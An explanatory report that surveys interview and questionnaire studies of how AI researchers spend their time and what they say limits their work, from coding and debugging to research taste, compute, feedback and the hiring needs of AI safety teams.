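# What AI Researchers Say Limits Their Own Work: Interviews and Surveys

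## What counts as a bottleneck, and who has been asked

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable or safer. Since 2022, several research groups have interviewed or surveyed the people who do this work, asking how they spend their time, what holds their projects back and which parts of the job AI will speed up. The answers matter for public policy because a government that wants to help researchers has to choose between paying for processors, datasets and people. They also matter for forecasts of AI progress because the effect of automating research tasks depends on whether those tasks were holding research back.

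A bottleneck is the input or stage whose improvement would most increase the pace of research, and it need not be the one that takes the most time. Researchers' answers can therefore seem to contradict each other. A researcher may spend most of the week writing and repairing code and still say that the choice of idea, made in a few days at the start, decided what the project was worth. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports both answers from the same people. Both can be true, but someone who hears only one will conclude that research needs faster coding or better judgement, depending on which they hear.

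### The research cycle

Most experimental work on AI follows a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs and codes an experiment to test it, runs the experiment and analyses the result, which usually suggests another hypothesis.

One of the sample tasks that Owen showed to interviewees involves attention, a component of language models that relates each word of a text to the others. Comparing every word with every other word takes a lot of calculation, so a researcher might form the hypothesis that sparse attention, a variant that skips most of the comparisons, would do nearly as well with less calculation. This hypothesis involves both high-level planning (deciding whether efficiency is worth working on) and detailed planning (choosing which model to change and what to compare it with).

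The next step is engineering. Owen distinguishes prototype engineering, which produces a first working version, from performance engineering, which makes existing code faster or reduces its memory use, and treats debugging as a third category. Running the experiment may take one command if the model is small. A large run uses many machines, and someone has to reserve them, watch for faults and deal with whatever breaks. The researcher then analyzes the results. If the altered model scores lower, the researcher must work out whether sparse attention is a bad idea or the code has a mistake. Finding out can require a smaller loop inside the larger one, with its own hypothesis and test. Researchers also read other people's work and talk to colleagues throughout.

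The loop needs several inputs. *Compute* is processor time, which researchers often count in GPU-hours, one graphics processor running for one hour. AI companies must divide it among experiments, the final training runs of new models, and serving customers. *Data* is the text, code, images or human judgements that a model learns from, and the material that researchers hold back for testing. *Evaluation* is finding out what a model can do. It often relies on benchmarks, which are reusable sets of problems with a scoring procedure, but it also includes running experiments and interpreting their results.

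People are also an input, and researchers tend to divide what people contribute into two skills. Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments. Execution is the ability to turn a chosen idea into working code and a completed experiment.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

A researcher who names a bottleneck may mean the activity that takes the most time, the input they would buy more of, or the input whose lack stopped or changed a project. For example, a researcher might spend thirty hours a week debugging, want a bigger grant to hire a second engineer, and have dropped a study last year because no suitable dataset existed. This person could truthfully answer debugging, talent or data, depending on how a survey words the question.

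The natural way to learn how researchers spend their time is to list activities and ask what share of the week each takes. A small online survey of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, did roughly this in 2022. So did METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in a much larger survey of technical workers. People find these questions hard to answer. Owen could not put a figure on planning time because activities overlap, as when a person plans the next experiment while coding the current one. When METR screened its responses for poor data, the most common problem by far was that respondents had divided their working time in impossible ways. Even a correct figure would not show whether the time spent on an activity was delaying the research.

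A question about spending comes closer to that. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a question in which respondents imagined that the budget of their current or most recent project had doubled and named the first thing they would spend it on. Their answers show what a little more of each input is worth to them, given how much they have of the others. The answers also depend on prices and on what money can buy. For example, the only way to buy research taste is to hire someone who has it.

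CSET's respondents also rated how important compute, data and talent had been to the success of their most significant project. A high rating does not by itself show that an input was a bottleneck, because an input can be both indispensable and plentiful.

CSET asked how often in the past two years respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. This question has the advantage of being about real events, whereas the doubled budget was hypothetical. But people can report only on plans they made. A doctoral student who has never considered training a very large model has never rejected the plan for lack of processors, so these counts may understate a shortage that everyone has learned to work around.

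In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked researchers to recall a project of at least a month and imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then asked how much sooner the project would have finished and what would have kept it from going even faster. These questions concern what would limit research if thinking were abundant. Those limits may differ from current ones, so a study of either cannot replace a study of the other.

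### From time share to speedup

Time shares do support one useful calculation. Let p be the share of working time that a task takes, and s the factor by which that task speeds up. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the part that stays the same, plus p/s for the faster part. So:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the underlying argument in 1967.

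If coding takes half of a 40-hour week and AI makes it ten times faster (p = 0.5, s = 10), the 20 hours of coding shrink to 2 and the other 20 stay the same. The week's work then takes 22 hours, a speedup of about 1.8. If coding takes 70% of the week (p = 0.7), the same tool cuts the total to 14.8 hours, a speedup of about 2.7. Even if coding took no time, the other tasks would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when coding is half the job and about 3.3 when it is 70%. Well before the speedup reaches that limit, coding stops being the main use of time. In the 70% case, it falls to 2.8 hours out of 14.8, or 19%.

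By this formula, if choosing what to work on takes 5% of the week, doing it ten times faster raises the total pace by less than 5%. But the formula doesn't account for the value of the work. Researchers who say that ideas decide a project mean that a better choice would make the same hours of coding more valuable. This mostly explains why they can spend little time choosing ideas and still consider them decisive.

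The formula also holds only under two assumptions that research often breaks.

One assumption of Amdahl's formula is that the mix of tasks stays fixed. When coding takes less time, people write more code, including code they would not have bothered to write before. A note by METR (2026) therefore separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks compares the time needed with and without AI for the tasks a person would have done before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks the person chooses now. Uplift in value compares the total value of the work done with and without AI. Amdahl's formula, with p taken from the week before AI, gives the uplift on old tasks.

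The gap between the measures can be wide. Suppose the researcher whose week was half code still spends 20 hours on code and 20 on everything else after getting the tenfold tool. The week now yields ten times as much code. Without AI, the same work would have taken 200 hours of coding plus the other 20, or 220 hours instead of 40, so the uplift is 5.5 on new tasks, compared with 1.8 on old tasks. METR, in a mathematical companion to the note, argues that the uplift in value lies between the two. Where it falls depends on what the extra code was for. An interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand, for example, may add very little to a project.

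Contributors at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) cautions that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

The other assumption is that steps follow one after another, but they often overlap. If an experiment runs for three days and the researcher needs two of those days to code the next one, a tool that cuts the coding to an afternoon doesn't shorten the three-day cycle. The researcher can perhaps use the free time to prepare a better experiment, but results arrive no sooner unless there are spare processors to run more experiments at once. p measures only working hours, which can fall without reducing calendar time. Economists have richer formulas for such cases, in which labour and compute can partly replace each other.

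### The studies and their respondents

CSET came closest to a systematic sample. Its staff listed 27,172 authors with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people in industry from a random selection of LinkedIn profiles. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public record, contains the full questionnaire and notes 47 more responses that came through personal networks, which the team excluded from the main analysis.

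The other studies relied mainly on convenience samples, meaning people the investigators could reach. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers, recruited through publications, professional connections and referrals. Forethought's five interviewees all came from its existing contacts, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops and ten through networks and recommendations. METR reached 349 technical workers through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's acquaintances. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid roughly 70% of the participants.

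Two studies by MATS, a programme that trains new researchers in AI safety, put the question to employers. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues asked senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts what sort of people the field needed. MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviews about hiring are likely to turn up a shortage of people, which is a reason to compare these reports with CSET's, where respondents weighed talent against other inputs when spending an imaginary budget.

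Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers using a survey, interviews, and usage records from Claude Code, its coding agent. In the survey questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents place themselves on a scale from "all research" to "all engineering".

| Fieldwork | Study | Respondents | Method | Central question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2022 | Alignment workflow survey | 22 alignment researchers | Online survey | What tools would help alignment researchers work faster? |
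| Late spring to July 2022 | Gelles and colleagues, CSET | 533 AI researchers in the US, 410 with complete responses | Survey | Is compute the main constraint on AI research? |
| March 2024 | Forethought | 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies | Structured interviews | How fast would AI progress be if AI did all the research? |
| Winter and spring 2024 | yams and colleagues, MATS | 31 senior figures in AI safety | Interviews of 30–120 minutes | What kinds of people do safety teams need? |
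| 2024 (published in August) | Owen, Epoch AI | 8 AI researchers and engineers | Semi-structured interviews of one hour | Which parts of AI R&D could AI automate? |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | 132 engineers and researchers, 53 of whom also gave interviews | Survey, interviews, usage records | How is AI changing work at the company? |
| August–September 2025 | Field and colleagues | 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits | Semi-structured interviews of 40–60 minutes | How might AI automate AI research, and with what risks? |
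| October–December 2025 | MATS | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Interviews | What skills do AI safety organisations lack? |
| February–April 2026 | METR | 349 technical workers | Survey | How much more valuable is people's work with AI tools? |

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks a fixed list of questions and is free to follow up. The format suits a subject in which people use the same word for different things, but counting the opinions of five or eight interviewees is a poor way to estimate how common those opinions are in the profession.

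The dates of the answers matter as much as the numbers, because respondents had different AI tools. The alignment researchers of 2022 were asked about GPT-3, a text generator that most of them could use for little beyond drafting and brainstorming. In August 2025 Anthropic's staff had Claude Opus 4, and by early 2026 METR's respondents had an average of seven months' experience with agents that write and run code themselves. A researcher who accurately said in 2022 that coding took most of their week might no longer be able to say so in 2026, even in the same job.

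Interviews and surveys provide little evidence from inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models. The interviews by Forethought, Owen, and Field and colleagues together reached at most 19 current or former employees of large AI companies, and fewer if anyone took part in more than one study. Anthropic's 132 respondents are the only large group known to work at such a company, and they were answering their employer's questions about its own product.

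## How machine-learning researchers divide their time

Owen's eight interviews for Epoch AI in 2024 provide the fullest description of how machine-learning researchers spend their days. Coding agents were not yet a normal part of the job, so participants described work in which people still wrote and fixed most of the code themselves.

### The Epoch AI interviews

Owen invited people who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. Three of the eight participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Half had helped develop large language models, mostly on the training side. The others worked on improving models after training, on new architectures and algorithms, or on interpretability, which is the study of what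 happens inside a model. Six mainly did technical work, and two mainly managed.

The interview guide allotted only 10 to 20 minutes of the hour to the participant's own work. The rest went to predictions about automation and feedback on sample tests for AI systems. For the part about their own work, participants described a typical day and then their main tasks in more detail, but they did not fill in a list of activities or add up their hours.

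Owen then looked for recurring themes in the answers and counted how many people raised each one. When the study reports that six participants emphasised something, the other two may have agreed without mentioning it.

### The tasks they described

Owen identifies the participants only as P1 to P8. Their descriptions fill in the research cycle with examples.

For P1, high-level planning meant working out which problem was important and where there was room to make progress. In detailed planning, P4 would predict that a certain change would improve some property of the system by a certain amount, then design an experiment to test the prediction. Sometimes a senior adviser supplies the idea and a junior researcher works out the experiments.

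Engineering starts with a prototype. When P8 noticed something odd in a big model, they would first reproduce it in the simplest possible example. P3 would start with a simple baseline and gradually add complexity. Performance engineering comes later and takes longer. P8 would write a version, check that it was correct, time it, and rework the slow part. P1 had even reverse-engineered the design of AI chips to write faster code for them.

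Datasets go through the same stages. P5 described adjusting the training data mixture, seeing how the model performed and evaluating it again, and said this kind of work takes a lot of research effort.

P5 also gave the clearest account of debugging. In P5's example, a program fails to load a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model, from an external library, and nobody knows why. The researcher first runs the program on one machine instead of several and checks whether the model trains as expected. If it does, the researcher puts the complications back one at a time until something breaks. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging for something as complex as UL2, a method of training language models on a mixture of objectives.

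Running large experiments involves a lot of administration. P4 kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments with a timetable for each, and had to consult the documentation for the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. P5 would launch a batch of experiments and then try to make sure none failed because of a faulty machine or an error midway, a task P1 called "babysitting".

Analysis often means reading through a model's mistakes. In P2's example, a model gets half of the questions in a category right, and the researcher finds that most of its errors come from one behaviour. The researcher then knows what to try to fix.

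Six participants also talked about spending time on communication, mostly informal conversation within a project. P4 had to keep up with messages because unanswered questions were blocking ongoing work. Writing the paper mattered less, and P3 found it the easiest part because the material was ready by then. Seven participants mentioned studying other people's work, usually early in a project. P3 would do a short literature review to check that an idea was new.

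### Planning is quick and engineering is slow

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and hypothesis creation are extremely important to a project. P3 explained that the choice of topic matters so much because an uninteresting topic makes the whole project uninteresting, however well the researcher carries it out. Yet participants' descriptions suggested that planning takes little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time.

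Owen adds that planning is quick to the extent that researchers set aside time for it at all. A researcher may change a hypothesis after reading a paper in the morning, then change it again after finding a bug in the afternoon. P8 argued that when the work is truly new, writing the code yourself is part of the research, because you see every decision and can revisit it when something fails. On a timesheet, all of this would count as reading, debugging and coding. The interviews therefore support the claim that researchers set aside little time for planning, but not the stronger claim that they do little of it.

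The study's few percentages come from a different part of the interview, where participants considered how much of their time an AI system could save if it could do certain sample tasks. P4 thought that a system able to implement and run well-defined experiments would take over 60% of P4's working time, and mentioned spending at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone. P8 thought the same ability would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen places five participants closer to P4's view and three closer to P8's. P3 estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging.

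Combining these figures into an average week would be a mistake because they come from different people, and P3's is a share of coding time while P4's is a share of all work. P4's and P8's figures differ because P4's projects contained a lot of work that someone could specify in advance, while P8's contained little.

### Seniority and scale

Senior participants, who had moved towards managing other researchers, spent less of the day on engineering. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a shorter web version of the study, Owen (2024) says that engineering and debugging were a core part of the work in all cases, but in the full report he says "most cases". The two versions are easier to reconcile given P6's remark that people in AI who are not doing engineering are almost always directly managing people who are, since many of a manager's meetings are about code.

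The size of the experiments made a bigger difference. Only two participants described organising and monitoring runs as separate tasks, and for both this work was a significant part of the job. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. P5 said that much of the work on problems in large computing clusters would never appear in a typical research paper. A survey that reaches mostly academics may therefore miss work that is common at the companies training the largest models.

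A newer list of tasks, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), covers this labour in more detail. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run" alone has three branches, for monitoring experiments, maintaining the hardware and keeping the service stable for customers. The list is modelled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy. Its closest entry to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, the first so broad that it could cover almost anything done with a computer. Epoch's staff drew up their list from existing literature and brainstorming, and rated how far AI automates each task, but did not estimate how many hours people spend on it.

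### The missing numbers

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how a sizeable group of machine-learning researchers spend their working week. Owen recommended screen recording as a next step, and P8 had suggested tracking researchers' time to find out which problems take it up.

METR's early 2026 survey would be the best source of survey figures on how researchers divide their time. Its 349 respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR's report does not analyse the shares of time that respondents gave, because METR lacked the capacity, and METR does not seem to have published them since. The data will need careful handling because some of the answers were impossible. METR flagged a response if its shares added up to 150% of the week even on the lowest reading, and added a second flag at 300%.

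*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would track how researchers spend their time. An AI system would look at the researcher's screen and sort the activity into categories such as designing experiments, debugging, directing a coding assistant or reviewing its output. As of March 2026 the software did not yet exist, and companies would have to decide how to protect their employees' privacy. Planning would be hard to measure even with a perfect record of the screen, because researchers can solve problems away from it, for example on a walk.

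Software developers' use of time has been studied more than researchers', and the results depend heavily on which activities a survey lists. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers reported spending about 12% of the week on meetings and communication, 11% on coding and 9% on debugging. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their time writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares earlier studies and finds that surveys with detailed lists put active coding at 11–16% of the week. When "coding" also includes related activities such as debugging and restructuring old code, the share rises above 60%.

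By Amdahl's formula, making coding instantaneous would speed up the old mix of work by a factor of at most 1.12 if coding takes 11% of the week, and at most 2.5 if it takes 60%. Owen's participants were plainly using the broad sense when they said that engineering takes up their time, so any forecast based on their answers has to use it too.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an approximate breakdown of about 80 hours of researcher time spent over ten days on a single project, in which AI agents wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Defining the problem took 8 hours, and collecting and formatting the source material took 10. Building, testing and running the software pipeline took 42 hours, or 52.5% of the total, even though the agents wrote all of the questions. These proportions are close to what Owen's participants described, but one short project can't establish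 what is typical.

### Working with agents

AI tools change how engineers spend their time. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) analyzes screen recordings from 74 of the coding tasks in its experiment. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. The developers were maintaining existing software, so the findings apply more to the engineering part of research than to the rest.

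In *Atria Dawn* (September 2026), Guo, Gui and colleagues describe how they built a language model for research and engineering work, using 769 task records from 56 participants. Nearly all of the tasks involved AI. For 455 completed tasks, participants estimated how long their own part would have taken without AI. They estimated more than eight hours for 27% of tasks and two hours or less for 16.5%, and judged that a third would not have been feasible. These hypothetical hours indicate the size of the tasks people handed over, not how they spent their day.

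The same records show that people still did some of the debugging, but now mostly by explaining and diagnosing. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task and how they got past it. In 35% of 588 cases a person supplied context or clarified what was wanted, and in another 35% a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People edited part of the work themselves in 3% of cases and took it over in fewer than 1%. The agents recovered without help in 23%.

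Logs of agent use at OpenAI cover far more work, but they measure the agents' activity, not the staff's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below total human labour before June 2026. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at 5.7 for November.

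OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch's list of tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, tasks that had burdened P4 and P5 two years earlier. Over the same period, researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Researchers probably now lose less time to such problems, but OpenAI did not measure how much.

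High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code to pursue it may take thousands of lines.

When AI agents do the whole job, they can spend most of the elapsed time waiting. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tracks AI research agents as they prepare data, train models and submit them for grading. In six runs aimed at AIME, a mathematics test, waiting, submission and grading together took up 76–91% of the elapsed time. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the share ranged from 35% to 95%. A human researcher would not report most of those hours as work, since a person can do something else while a model trains.

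METR (2026) ran a role-playing game in which three people acted out what a researcher might do in those hours with agents much stronger than today's. Players no longer spent days developing an idea, because an agent could build a first version in a couple of hours. They spent all their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and checking the work when it was near the limit. They also had to plan their projects around the night, when the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work if given a long, well-defined task.

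## What alignment researchers say slows them down

Alignment research includes two kinds of work, empirical and conceptual. Empirical researchers write code and run experiments on models, much as Owen's participants did. Conceptual researchers work mainly through reasoning, writing or mathematics, and some never run experiments. More engineers would speed up most experiments but would not help a researcher stuck on a proof.

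### Time use in 2022

The 2022 alignment workflow survey asked alignment researchers what they did all day, to help its organisers build AI tools for them. The survey came out on 22 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and got 22 responses. Every question was optional. About half of the respondents communicated their research mainly through the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, so the sample probably leans towards conceptual work. The organisers used GPT-3 to extract key points from the written answers and published few counts, so it is rarely clear how many people shared a complaint.

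Overall, respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. The list for conceptual researchers began with reading papers and forum posts, followed by writing notes and posts and trying to work out which research directions made sense. Proofs were lower on the list. Programmers and interpretability researchers spent by far the most time coding and debugging. Besides ordinary bugs, they mentioned getting programs to run on several GPUs, getting reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) to work, and staring at plots of a network's internal values.

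The survey's only figures on how respondents spent their time are a few individual estimates. One respondent spent 70–75% of their interpretability time on coding and debugging. Another, who ran reinforcement-learning experiments, spent 50% on programming, 20% on reading and 15% on developing ideas. This respondent thought developing ideas probably had the highest impact, even though it got the least time. Owen found the same split two years later among machine-learning researchers in general.

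Conceptual researchers gave very different estimates of how they spend their time. One spent 60% of it thinking alone. Another spent 45% writing and editing blog posts, and said a lot of this was figuring things out along the way. A third spent 20% "staring into space and letting ideas bubble up". They considered this extremely important but could not describe it further because they had no conscious access to what was happening.

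Amdahl's formula, which would limit the blog writer's speedup from instantaneous writing to about 1.8, is misleading here. If the person thinks by writing, a program that produces the post skips the research as well as the typing.

One respondent spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas but found it the most valuable thing they did, and said they lacked the network to do more of it. Another spent about 5% of their time talking to knowledgeable people and called it very important. When the organisers asked where insights came from, the most common answer was talking to others, ahead of reading and writing. These people wanted more conversations rather than faster ones, and that shortage can't be seen in a calculation based on how they currently spend their time.

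### What frustrated them

Another survey question was about "the largest/most frustrating bottlenecks in your work", with three examples in brackets: too many papers to read, slow writing, and difficulty generating research ideas. All three became headings in the results. The examples probably prompted some of the answers, though they may also have been common bottlenecks anyway.

Respondents found it hard to pick out relevant papers, keep up with the literature and understand what they read. One suspected that other people had already had the same ideas under different names, and that finding those people would save a lot of time. Writing was also slow, and some respondents had trouble deciding what to write or explaining ideas accessibly.

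Respondents described several different difficulties with ideas. Some struggled to formulate a problem or choose a direction. Others had a theory but could not turn it into an experiment, and one found it really hard to think of concrete experiments that would advance the theory. Those working mathematically had to find a suitable model for an intuitive idea before they could start looking for a proof. Another respondent had far too many ideas to organise, and had to keep some notes on paper for security, so could not search them by keyword.

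Coding was a bottleneck for people who did experiments. One interpretability researcher said it was slow partly for lack of colleagues, because someone working alone on a large program has to relearn each part when they return to it. When several people share the work, one of them has usually worked on any given part recently, so N collaborators get through it more than N times as easily.

Respondents also complained about a lack of feedback. One said their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing, and valued collaboration for that reason. Lack of feedback may matter more than its modest place in the results suggests, because researchers who can't tell good ideas from bad ones will also misdirect their reading, writing and coding.

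Nobody ranked these complaints or estimated what removing each one would do. The question also combined "largest" with "most frustrating", and a bug can frustrate a researcher without delaying anything important. The tools respondents wanted may also indicate what slows them down. Many strongly agreed that feedback on drafts from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers would make them more productive. They also saw value in research summaries, but were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts written by GPT.

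Some worried that easing one bottleneck would worsen another. If writing aids made writing easier, one respondent pointed out, people might publish more undigested thoughts, and readers would have more trouble finding good material. Another expected readers to overlook good ideas from newcomers among the extra writing.

Respondents also answered a more speculative question, similar to the one Forethought later put to company researchers, about what they would have hundreds of simulated clones of themselves work on. They chose interpretability, generating hypotheses, reading widely in mathematics, and building datasets. One respondent, who expected to need somebody to judge ideas even with that much labour, would have had a couple of clones learn neuroscience, psychology and sociology. Those clones would never produce alignment work and would spend much of their time rejecting bad proposals.

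The complaints about coding are probably the most dated part of the survey. Those about feedback depended less on the tools of the day.

### The demand for engineers and experimenters

Later evidence on what slows alignment research comes largely from employers. When an organisation looks harder for one kind of person than another, its managers are judging what would help most, given their current staff and money. Hiring needs are therefore a better guide to bottlenecks than the share of time researchers spend on each task, but only for work the organisation has already decided to do.

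Before the workflow survey, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, people worried about future AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong, but with GPT-3 they could look for some of the same problems in a real system. This required custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

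Jones's test for applicants was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. In a message advertising the post to a mailing list, Jones wrote that contributions like these are "what all our research reduces to". The post is a recruitment pitch, so its emphasis on a shortage is unsurprising. It also describes how engineering and research had merged at the company. Some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and trying variants of a model's design, while one of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. The shortage of "engineers" therefore includes a shortage of people who can interpret results.

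By early 2024, employers' requests had become more specific. From their 31 interviews for MATS, yams and colleagues drew three archetypes:

- **Iterators** are strong experimenters. They run one study after another, learn quickly from each result and know what they will try next.
- **Connectors** link theory to experiment. They use original conceptual thinking to choose experiments and open up new research agendas.
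- **Amplifiers** know enough about the research to take part in it, but do most good as managers and communicators.

Experienced researchers often fit more than one description. The interviews were anonymous, and the results are the interviewers' summary of a consensus, without a count of who said what. The priorities differed by type of organisation:

| Who was hiring or funding | Priority in early 2024 |
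|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators over amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (fewer than 10 full-time staff) | Iterators over machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers over iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators over connectors |

Safety teams at the large companies had a backlog of experiments they wanted to run and questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced researchers who could design and run a series of studies without much direction. Almost every role required very strong software skills, because people without them risked being overwhelmed by the company's code.

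Small organisations typically began with one connector who had a new idea and needed a team to pursue it, so they had little use for a second connector. At around 20 employees, they started to need people who could manage staff and projects. Funders told the interviewers that they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see proposals on a few promising existing directions than on many speculative new ones. Universities also mainly wanted iterators, although they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

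Employers wanted few connectors, but they may still have needed more good ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation would benefit from another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, since many such people do not have very good ones. yams and colleagues suspected that training programmes were attracting too many inexperienced connectors. Ideas were plentiful, but the research taste needed to produce good ones was rare and hard to recognise in advance.

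Their main example of an iterator is Ethan Perez, an empirical alignment researcher. His own standards for collaborators fit the description. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez write that he puts 70% of the weight on "getting ideas to work quickly".

### How many people, and which ones matter most

The number of people an organisation wants can be a poor guide to its bottleneck. In the comments on the report, one of its contributors recalled that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

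A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the ranking. The team considered managers its most important hires and expected management capacity to limit its growth. The commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's major papers would have been impossible.

The contributor replied that the two accounts were compatible, because each manager makes it possible to hire another 5 to 10 iterators. The contributor roughly estimated that the manager is responsible for about half of the team's output, equivalent to 2.5 to 5 employees. An organisation can therefore want several iterators for every manager but be unable to use more of them until it hires another manager. Management is then the bottleneck, even though most of the vacancies are for iterators.

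MATS began the project to check a common claim in the field that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. The early interviews partly supported the claim, but it applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep research insight. Several interviewees wanted a manager with strong research vision but had found that such people tended to be worse at compromise. They settled for people skills, since existing leaders could supply the vision.

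### Whether employers know what the field needs

One objection to all of this is that employers can only report what their current projects lack, and the people most likely to start a new line of research are the least likely to fit a vacancy in an existing one. One reader compared asking an existing organisation how many connectors it needs to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

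In a comment on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, the version of the report on the discussion site LessWrong, a critic argued more broadly that what people working on alignment say they could use help with may differ from what it would take to solve the problem. The critic thought that most of the field was studying what is easiest to study. In this view, experiments on current models attract money and people because they produce results that others can check, whether or not they bear on the hardest questions about future systems.

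The critic argued that whether the combined opinion of people in the field is the best guide available depends on how well the field knows how to turn effort into progress. If it does not know, it needs newcomers to bring different approaches, which no existing team will advertise for. The critic's impression was that nearly all alignment experts, at least a couple of years earlier, would have agreed that their own plans would not work.

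Funders could also fail to notice the shortage. If they rarely pay young researchers to spend three years on alignment without a detailed plan, few young researchers will try. Funders will then see few promising candidates and conclude that there is little to fund.

Another commenter defended experiments, arguing that the most useful research often starts when somebody tries something very simple, gets an unexpected result and investigates it. The commenter added that theorists have a harder time finding out when they are wrong. If this is right, hiring more iterators could produce new research directions as well as more work on other people's ideas.

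yams and colleagues replied that by "talent needs" they had meant jobs and funding that could use talent. Their claim was descriptive, and which jobs ought to exist was beyond the report's scope. They added that there were few openings for purely theoretical work, and encouraged anyone who disliked this to found organisations, mentor people or petition funders. They also changed the title, so that it now refers to the needs of safety *teams*.

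Another worry was that each additional iterator would achieve less. The contributor who had reported the requests for 50 iterators replied that the organisations were pursuing varied agendas, and that each could probably take on more than 100 iterators if it had the managers and the money.

The reply about wording is fair, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point. The interviews show what would speed up the agendas that already had teams and funding in 2024. If those agendas are good, a shortage of iterators and managers was holding back the field. Otherwise, extra staff would have produced more results without bringing a solution much closer, and the bottleneck was the choice of agenda.

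### What alignment researchers thought of the agendas

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They also generally did not think that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well.

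Yet respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, two of the most established areas, and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer these areas because progress in them is more tangible and prestigious, which is close to the streetlight argument. The survey did not test this explanation. A researcher could think interpretability is the most promising direction and still want more people to try something else. Berg and colleagues work for AE Studio, a company that pursues alignment approaches it considers neglected, so they have a stake in concluding that the field neglects some approaches.

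Respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. Researchers can believe that the field is off course and still see value in its work.

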